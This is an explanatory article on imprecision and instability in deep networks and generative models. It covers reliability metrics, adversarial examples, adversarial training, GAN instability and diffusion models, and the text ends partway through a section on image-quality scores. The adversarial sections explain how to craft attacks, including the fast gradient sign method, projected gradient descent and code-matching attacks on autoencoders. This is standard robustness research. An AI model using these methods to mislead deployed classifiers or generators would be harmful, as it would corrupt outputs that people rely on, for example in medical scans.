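# Imprecision and instability in deep neural networks and generative models

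## What precision and stability mean for a neural network

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks transcribe speech, reconstruct medical scans, draw pictures and run chatbots. Since 2013, researchers have documented two kinds of fault in them. Imprecision means that details of the output don't match the facts, the measured data or the request, such as a wrong date in a biography or a picture with four chairs when the user asked for three. Instability means that the output changes a lot after a small change, or no change, in the input or the training procedure.

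Both concerns are older than neural networks. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with approximate computation, traditionally judges its methods on accuracy and stability. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) argued that deep learning had not yet faced the same scrutiny. Users have a similar worry. In a study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI.

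### A function with trained weights

The plainest kind of network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds another list (the biases) and then bends the result. A common choice of bend, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without the bends, all the layers together could do no more than a single layer. Gottschling and colleagues write the whole thing as

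$$\Psi(x) = V_L(\rho(V_{L-1}(\rho(\ldots \rho(V_1(x)))))), \qquad V_j x = W_j x + b_j$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\rho$ is the bend, and $W_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and biases of layer $j$.

Training sets the weights and biases. The computer compares the network's output with the right output for the training examples, averages the errors into one number (the loss), and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction lowers it. This usually produces a network with small errors on the training examples, but the data alone do not determine how it behaves between and around them. Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that infinitely many models fit any given set of data, so a network's predictions also depend on its architecture and, unless someone shows otherwise, on details of the training algorithm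 and the starting point.

Some of those details are random, including the starting weights, the order of the examples and, for some image generators, fresh noise added at every training step. A number called the seed makes these random draws repeatable, and two people who follow the same recipe with different seeds end up with different networks. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) also includes a source of variation that no seed controls. Processors working in parallel add up numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. In the paper's experiments, this barely affected the measured quality of the images.

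### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier maps an input to one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A generative model produces new data, such as text, images or video. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of a generative model as producing new examples that appear to come from the same distribution as the training data. This aim does not require the examples to be true. A convincing photograph of a street that does not exist satisfies it, and a fluent sentence with a wrong date seems to as well.

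A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generative model made of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, which trains the generator to make images that pass as real. After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes an image in one pass.

To train a diffusion model, the computer gradually adds noise to real images until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the computer starts from random noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. Coarse shapes appear before fine details. A text prompt can steer the steps. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, rates diffusion models and their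 close relatives as the best current choice for generating samples, while GANs have become less common.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each token becomes part of the input for every later one, so one different token near the start can lead to a different answer.

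Temperature controls how randomly the program picks. The network first gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At a temperature $T$ of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen. Its chance falls to 62% at $T = 2$ and rises to 88% at $T = 0.5$. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, where by convention the program always takes the most probable token.

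### Three comparisons that reveal instability

The simplest comparison is to run the same input again. If the same model gives different outputs for the same input and settings, this is called nondeterminism. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, meaning language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database, and ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero to remove the deliberate randomness, and the agents still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the hardware. But reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer users no temperature setting, so those ran on the provider's defaults, and ordinary random sampling may account for part of their variation.

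Another comparison is between a network's outputs before and after a slight change to the input, called a perturbation. This could be a faint change to the pixels of an image, or a rewording such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The comparison only works if the right output stays the same, or nearly the same. A network that reads scans should change its output when a small tumour appears, and much of the argument about stability is over which small changes should matter.

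One can also hold the inputs fixed and retrain the model. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of an image generator with the same recipe but different random seeds, then drew ten sets of images from each copy. The spread in a standard quality score was 3.2 times as large between copies as between sets from a single copy. Someone using a finished model never sees this variation, because they have only one copy, but it matters a lot to anyone testing whether a new recipe is better than an old one.

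### Measuring sensitivity and confidence

Where inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, sensitivity has an exact measure. Take an input $y$ and every other input $z$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For each $z$, divide the change in output by the change in input. The largest of these ratios is the local Lipschitz constant, which Gottschling and colleagues write as

$$L^{\varepsilon}(\Phi, y) = \sup_{0 < d_2(z,y) \le \varepsilon} \frac{d_1(\Phi(z), \Phi(y))}{d_2(z,y)}$$

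Here $\Phi$ is the network, $d_1$ measures distance between outputs, $d_2$ measures distance between inputs, and "sup" is in effect the maximum.

A toy network with a single ReLU can be stable or very sensitive, depending on the input and the size $\varepsilon$ of the neighbourhood around it. Let $f(x) = 100 \cdot \max(0, x - 1)$. Around $x = 0.5$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the output stays at zero, so the local Lipschitz constant is 0. Around $x = 1$, it is 100. If $\varepsilon$ grows to 1, the neighbourhood of $x = 0.5$ extends past the bend at $x = 1$, and its constant rises to 50. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) contrasts the local constant with the global one, which covers all possible inputs and is 100 in this example.

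*Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that the constant is an upper bound, so the actual change may be smaller. A low constant does not guarantee a good network, since a network that gives the same output for every input has a constant of zero but is useless.

Text is harder, because there is no agreed distance between two sentences. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide an agent's success rate on reworded instructions by its success rate on the originals, and cap the result at 1. This ratio can hide changes in individual outcomes. If rewording turns three successes into failures and three failures into successes, the ratio is still 1.

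Calibration concerns a different question, namely whether a system's stated confidence deserves belief. A system is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The standard way to check is to sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \right|$$

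Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. Their average confidence is $\bar{c}_b$, and a share $\bar{y}_b$ of them are right. A classifier's probabilities can be badly off when read as confidence. Scorzato points to classifiers that mislabel an image with over 99% confidence, even though people cannot tell it apart from an image that the classifiers label correctly.

The word "precision" has several meanings. As the opposite of imprecision, it means exactness of content. Engineers also use it for the number of digits a chip keeps in its arithmetic, and people who evaluate image generators use it for the share of generated samples that look real. A language model can therefore calculate to many digits and still give a false date, and an image generator can score high on precision with realistic pictures of things nobody requested. Diefenbacher and colleagues call a generative network precise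 when its estimates of its own uncertainty are well calibrated.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks, and each solves 80% of them on average. System A always solves the same eight and fails the other two. System B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on every attempt. If each system attempts every task five times, System A solves 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, while the expected share for System B is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

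*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this count as pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and it reverses the ranking.

| | Average success | All five runs succeed (pass^5) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | Outcome consistency |
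| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| System B | 80% | 33% | 99.97% | 0.36 |

The last column uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues. A task with success rate $p$ scores $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Systems A and B are the two extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the lower bound. When runs share a condition that makes success more or less likely, the chance that all $k$ succeed is at least the average success rate to the power $k$. In the example, the shared condition is the task, and System B meets the bound exactly because its chance of success is the same on every task. The chance that all $k$ succeed also cannot exceed the average success rate, and System A reaches that upper limit. So if repeated runs of one task are independent, any system that averages 80%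 must score between 33% and 80% on pass^5, but the average doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats reliability as reproducible success and separates the tasks an agent solves on every run from those it solves only sometimes. System A would have eight tasks in the first group no matter how many times the test was repeated. System B would have about three, and they would probably be a different three in a new set of five runs.

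For most purposes System A is easier to work with, since its owner can find the two tasks it always fails and give them to a person. Its confidence can also be more informative. If both systems assign 80% confidence to every task, both are perfectly calibrated, but System A could instead assign 100% to eight tasks and 0% to the other two and be right every time. System B's confidence can't be more informative than 80% on every task. System B is better when answers are easy to check, as with computer code that must pass automatic tests. Its first five attempts at a task will almost always include a success, whereas System A will never solve its last two tasks.

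### When variation is wanted

Whether variation is a fault depends on how many outputs would satisfy the request. A request for an account balance has one right answer, but an enormous number of poems would satisfy a request for a poem about the sea, and a tool that wrote the same poem every time would be a poor one. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about brainstorming tools. Many tasks allow variation in some respects but not in others. In the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, the agent may phrase its messages in any way and look up records in any order, but it must leave the database in one specific state and give the customer the required information.

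Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more variety from a language model, but it increases creativity less than people often assume. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, had a model write stories from a fixed prompt at different temperatures. Temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) describes an experiment with OLMo-7B, a small language model, on 250 prompts for creative tasks at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. To score high on novelty, text had to be both original and good. As the temperature rose, novelty first increased because the model produced rarer phrases, then fell as the writing got worse. The best temperature differed from task to task.

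## From 2013: small changes to an input that change the answer

By 2013, deep networks had set records in recognising speech and photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network that does well on unseen data can still fail to recognise a photograph after a change too faint for anyone to see. Researchers had generally assumed that such a network would behave smoothly around each input. They expected it to keep recognising a photograph of a bus, for example, because so faint a change cannot turn the bus into something else.

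They went looking for failures directly. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact solution is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. Unlike training, this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to lower the loss for the wrong label.

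The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried. It worked on small networks that read handwritten digits, on the photograph classifier AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the typical change to a pixel was under 1% of the brightness range.

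Random noise does far less damage than tailored changes. One of the digit networks misclassified every image after tailored changes averaging 0.065 in size, but only 4.3% of images after random noise of size 0.3. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable to people, about half of the answers were still right. So the harmful changes lie in particular directions that random noise almost never takes.

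Adversarial examples made for one network can also cause errors in another network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then built adversarial examples against a network from one half and tested them on a network from the other, which misclassified 5.9% of them. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

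They also calculated an upper bound, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product limits the total magnification to about 790,000, even before counting the layers that rescale contrast. A product this large does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out.

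### Many tiny changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare but close to every point. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the simpler explanation that networks behave too much like linear functions.

Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If no input may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the way to raise the score most is to move every input by exactly $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score then rises by

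$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon \, m \, n$$

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, and every pixel value changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score for the right class. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. That could take the score from 0.5 to −0.5, which the logistic function converts to a drop in the probability of the right class from 62% to 38%. If the pixel values went up or down at random instead, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01.

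In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It gives the rate at which the loss $J$ changes as each pixel changes, and the same procedure that computes gradients during training can compute it. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

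where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ is the right label. This takes one gradient calculation instead of a long search. In the best-known case, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, it turned a panda into a "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with a larger and visible $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, it gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read those digits easily. Depth isn't needed either: a plain linear classifier that told 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99%.

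The linear account also explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks. On this account, a change misleads a network because of its direction, and networks trained for the same task learn similar directions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described faint patterns that can each make a network misclassify most natural photographs, and that also work on other networks.

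But a network with ReLUs is only piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an image and its gradient-sign version lie on different linear pieces, and that the network bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict version of the account, in which the network is linear between the two images, so the sum above is not exact for a deep network. The additive effect can still be real, since a function can bend many times and keep rising.

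### Training on the worst case

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on ordinary digits and versions altered by the gradient-sign method, regenerating the altered images as the network changed. The error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise during training made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

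Protection against a one-step attack may not extend to a stronger one, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large gradient-sign changes overfitted to them and had no resistance to attacks that took several steps. They restated the aim of training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

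The set $S$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make, such as those that alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner part finds the change that most raises the loss $L$ for the current network. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses.

For the inner part, they used projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

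$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the allowed limits whenever a step goes outside them. After several steps, the computer uses the altered images to update the weights, then moves on to the next batch.

If the search always found the worst change, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed attack could succeed. Mądry and colleagues couldn't prove that it always finds the worst change. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but there may still be a worse change that gradients do not lead to.

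Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this accuracy was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Adversarial training was also slower, because each update of the weights needed seven extra gradient calculations, and it required larger networks. Small networks trained against strong attacks gave the same answer for every image.

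### Features or defects

Why should resisting invisible changes make a network worse at ordinary photographs? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed change:

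$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Normal training uses it anyway, because it helps to predict the label. Adversarial training discourages the network from using it, and this can lower ordinary accuracy. The loss isn't inevitable for every kind of data, since Ilyas and colleagues also constructed an example in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. (Later proofs about unstable classifiers make the conflict more precise.)

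Their main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. They took the CIFAR-10 training photographs and assigned each of the ten classes a different target class by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog had the target "cat". They altered each photograph slightly until a normal network classified it as the target, then relabelled it with the target, so a person would see dogs labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

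The new network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Everything visible in its training set pointed to the wrong class, so if the changes had only exploited meaningless quirks of the old network, the new one could not have learned from them what real cats look like. When targets were chosen at random instead of by a fixed rule, accuracy was 63.3%.

In a converse test, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photographs to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained normally on these photographs was fairly robust. So both the data and the training method contribute to the weakness.

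Several researchers published replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered photographs also contained faint traces of robust features, so he trained a linear classifier on robust features alone. With the random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, so some of the result in that version came from such traces. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.81%, below chance, so the traces don't explain the result in this more important version of the experiment.

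Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered photographs that all had wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. He argued that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that errors can carry real information. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second model can learn the same association from that mistake. They regard this as the same process as in their own experiment. That seems right to me, though it also means the experiment can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

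The most damaging reply was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran modified the search so that it pushed an image towards the target class for one network while ten other networks kept giving the right answer. The resulting changes succeeded against the original network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes from the usual search. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the new changes, the trained network scored only 2.5% on real labels, because it had learned to match what was visible in the photographs to the wrong labels.

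Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can produce the weakness. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task. Once the network had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such defects exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that repairing defects will not be enough while networks also rely on fragile but useful features. Both sides' experiments support this narrower claim, and the kind of adversarial example found depends on the search method.

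There is less agreement about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) still distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

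### Early attacks on generative models

Training a network to model the data does not by itself remove the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative network that could also classify digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial ones. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) later attacked the generated images themselves.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the code) and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Two people could use one to save bandwidth by sending only the code. An attacker with a copy of the network could give the sender a picture of a kitten that the receiver's decoder would rebuild as a request for money.

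Kos and colleagues tried three ways of finding such a picture. They attached a classifier to the code and attacked that, searched for an input whose rebuilt image matched a target image, and searched for an input whose code matched the target's code. Attacking the classifier worked badly. On handwritten digits, it changed the classifier's answer every time, but many of the rebuilt images did not show the target digit. Matching the code worked best overall. On photographs of house numbers, it produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 rebuilt images, compared with about 5 of 100 for matching the rebuilt image. On the handwritten digits, random noise of the same size as the attacks' changes made no significant difference to the output.

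The autoencoders were harder to mislead than the classifiers, and the changes were sometimes noticeable. Kos and colleagues show twelve altered house numbers, of which two look like zeros to a person and two more could be read as either a zero or the original digit. Researchers later ran similar searches on networks that reconstruct medical scans, where even a small false detail could matter.

### Blur, noise and other everyday corruptions

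In practice, most degraded images result from ordinary causes such as camera shake, snow or excessive compression, not from an attack. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies fifteen such corruptions to a standard set of photographs, each at five strengths. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, as well as snow, fog and compression. A network's score is calculated by adding up its error rates over the five strengths of each corruption, dividing each total by AlexNet's total for the same corruption, and averaging the fifteen results.

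This measures typical damage, whereas an adversarial test is a search for the worst damage within a limit. The failure of training with random noise suggests that success on one doesn't imply success on the other. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small, bounded pixel changes are only a very small subset of the changes a network should withstand.

### Robust accuracy on a public leaderboard

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It is easy to overestimate, because a weak attack can make a defence seem more robust than it is. *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, describes a common test using a set of attacks called AutoAttack. Some of these attacks use the network's internals, and others use only its outputs. The leaderboard also covers common corruptions. As of May 2026, its rules restrict entries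 that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, since these often make attacks harder to compute without making the network much more robust. Researchers can also submit attacks designed for a specific defence, in case AutoAttack is too weak.

The RobustBench leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 test allows the same changes as Mądry and colleagues did, up to 8 on a scale of 255 for each pixel value. The top entry in the early standings was from October 2020, and the top entry in a later copy of the table, in *Initial Query*, a page on researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, is from 2023.

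| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Top entry from October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Top entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |

The 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack, so the real improvement is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests. Some of the improvement came from training the 2023 network on an additional 50 million synthetic images, about a thousand times the size of the original training set. The record in 2026 may well be higher than 71%. But even on one of the easiest photograph sets in the field, the 2023 network classified about 22 of every 100 images correctly when they were unaltered and incorrectly after they were tampered with.

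## From 2014: image generators that train unpredictably, and how they are scored

An image generator has no single right output, so it is harder to train and score than a classifier, whose errors are easy to count. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator against a discriminator, a design now called a GAN. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until nobody can tell the fakes from real money. In practice, training was often unstable. According to *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017), most GAN papers by then were about using trial and error to find designs that trained stably.

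### Two networks chasing each other

Let $G(z)$ be the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, and $D(x)$ the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image $x$ is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

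For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated images. If an image is three times as likely under the data as under the generator, this discriminator gives it a probability of 0.75. If the two distributions match, every image gets 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator facing the best discriminator can do no better than this, and that only an exact match achieves it.

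Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training makes the generator's distribution $p_g$ match the data distribution, provided that the discriminator becomes optimal before each generator update and the update acts directly on $p_g$. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) attaches a similar condition to the result. In practice, training updates the generator's weights rather than $p_g$ itself, and training the discriminator to its optimum every time would take far too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between one discriminator update and one generator update in their experiments.

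A game with two numbers shows how this can fail. One player controls $a$ and wants the product $ab$ to be small, while the other controls $b$ and wants it to be large. The balance point is $a = b = 0$. Both players follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, so $a$ becomes $a - 0.1b$ and $b$ becomes $b + 0.1a$. Each player's step would improve their own result if the other stayed still, but both are moving, so they circle the balance point and drift outwards. Their squared distance from it grows by exactly 1% at each step, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far away as at the start.

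In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues proposed giving the two networks different step sizes, so that one changes slowly enough for the other to keep up. They proved that training then settles at a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change alone. The proof requires smooth gradients, so it doesn't cover networks built from ReLUs, and the equilibrium may be a poor one. Their experiments still showed better results on several image datasets, including faces and bedrooms.

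### When the discriminator is too good

A better discriminator often gives the generator almost no guidance. The discriminator computes a score $s$ for an image and uses the logistic function to convert it to a probability $D$ that the image is real. The generator learns from the rate at which its loss changes with $s$. For the loss $\log(1 - D)$, this rate has size $D$. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001, the learning signal is also 0.001, so the generator learns least when its images are worst.

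Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed this and suggested that the generator minimise $-\log D$ instead. The rate then has size $1 - D$, which is 0.999 in the same example. But this fixes only the last step of the calculation. The signal must also pass back through the discriminator to the pixels, and Arjovsky and Bottou found a deeper problem there.

A generator that starts from 100 random numbers produces images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions. The space of all 64 by 64 colour images has 12,288 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Real photographs probably lie near a low-dimensional surface too, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. Two such surfaces in a huge space hardly ever coincide, even if they are very close. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists, and that its output is constant around almost every real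 and generated image. Its gradient there is zero, so small changes to a generated image do not affect the discriminator's output.

They checked this by training a well-known GAN design for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in under 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were very good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient under the original loss had shrunk by a factor of up to 100,000.

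With the $-\log D$ loss, the gradient grew instead and became noisier. Arjovsky and Bottou explain this with a simplified model in which the discriminator differs from the perfect one by random noise. The gradient is then one random number divided by another that is often close to zero, so its variance is infinite. They concede that the model assumes too much independence between the two numbers, but their measurements were consistent with its prediction, except for a GAN that had already converged. Updates with these gradients made the images noticeably worse.

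*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes a dilemma in which a weak discriminator gives the generator inaccurate feedback and a strong one gives it a gradient near zero. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) concludes that the changed loss eases vanishing gradients but makes training more unstable.

One remedy is to add noise to the discriminator's inputs, which thickens both surfaces until they overlap. Another is to measure the distance between the distributions differently. When the discriminator is optimal, training the generator on the original loss minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well one can tell two distributions apart. For two parallel lines, this divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however small the gap between them, so it provides no gradient for moving them closer. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability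 must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals the gap, so it shrinks as the lines move closer. Later GANs trained on an estimate of this distance.

### Mode collapse

A GAN can also train without obvious trouble but produce excellent pictures of very few things, a failure called mode collapse. A mode is a peak of the data distribution, such as one of the ten digits in a set of handwritten numbers. A collapsed generator might draw convincing 3s but no other digit, so examining a single image would not reveal the fault.

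The 2014 paper already described the danger, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it does best by turning every random input into whichever image the discriminator rates as most real. Once the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator can switch to another. This cycle may continue indefinitely, with the generator producing different images over time but little variety at any one moment.

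The choice of loss also matters. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, a step on the $-\log D$ loss is a step on

$$KL(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,JSD(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

where $JSD$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its minus sign means that this term pushes the two distributions apart, which looks like a defect in the method. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL$ averages $\log(p_g / p_{\text{data}})$ over generated images. Suppose the real photographs are half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes only cats. The $KL$ term is then $\log(1/0.5)$, or about 0.69. If the generator also made a few images that could never occur in the data, the term would be infinite. So this loss punishes unrealistic pictures severely and missing dogs only mildly. Maximum-likelihood training, the traditional method for generative models, uses the divergence in the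 opposite direction, $KL(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$. There the missing dogs would have an infinite cost, while unrealistic images would be cheap.

### What diffusion models changed

Diffusion models removed the opponent. In flow matching, a close relative that is now common, the computer mixes a training image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from image to noise:

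$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x, \varepsilon, t} \left\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\varepsilon - x) \right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary prediction task. The right answer for each mixture depends only on the image and the noise, not on another network that is also changing. Every training image is also used as a target. A network that had learned nothing about dogs would make large errors on mixtures that contain dogs, whereas a GAN's generator never has to account for any particular training image. This should make mode collapse during training much less likely.

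It did not remove chance from training, since the noise $\varepsilon$ is new at every update. Training can also still fail. When Dufour and colleagues raised the step size to the largest value they tested, three of ten copies of their smallest flow-matching network diverged.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

People can judge a trained generator by looking at its images, but they are slow and will probably miss a lack of variety. An early automatic measure, the Inception Score, was calculated by running generated images through a classifier called Inception. The score was high if the classifier labeled each image with high confidence and the labels varied across images. It did not compare the generated images with real ones.

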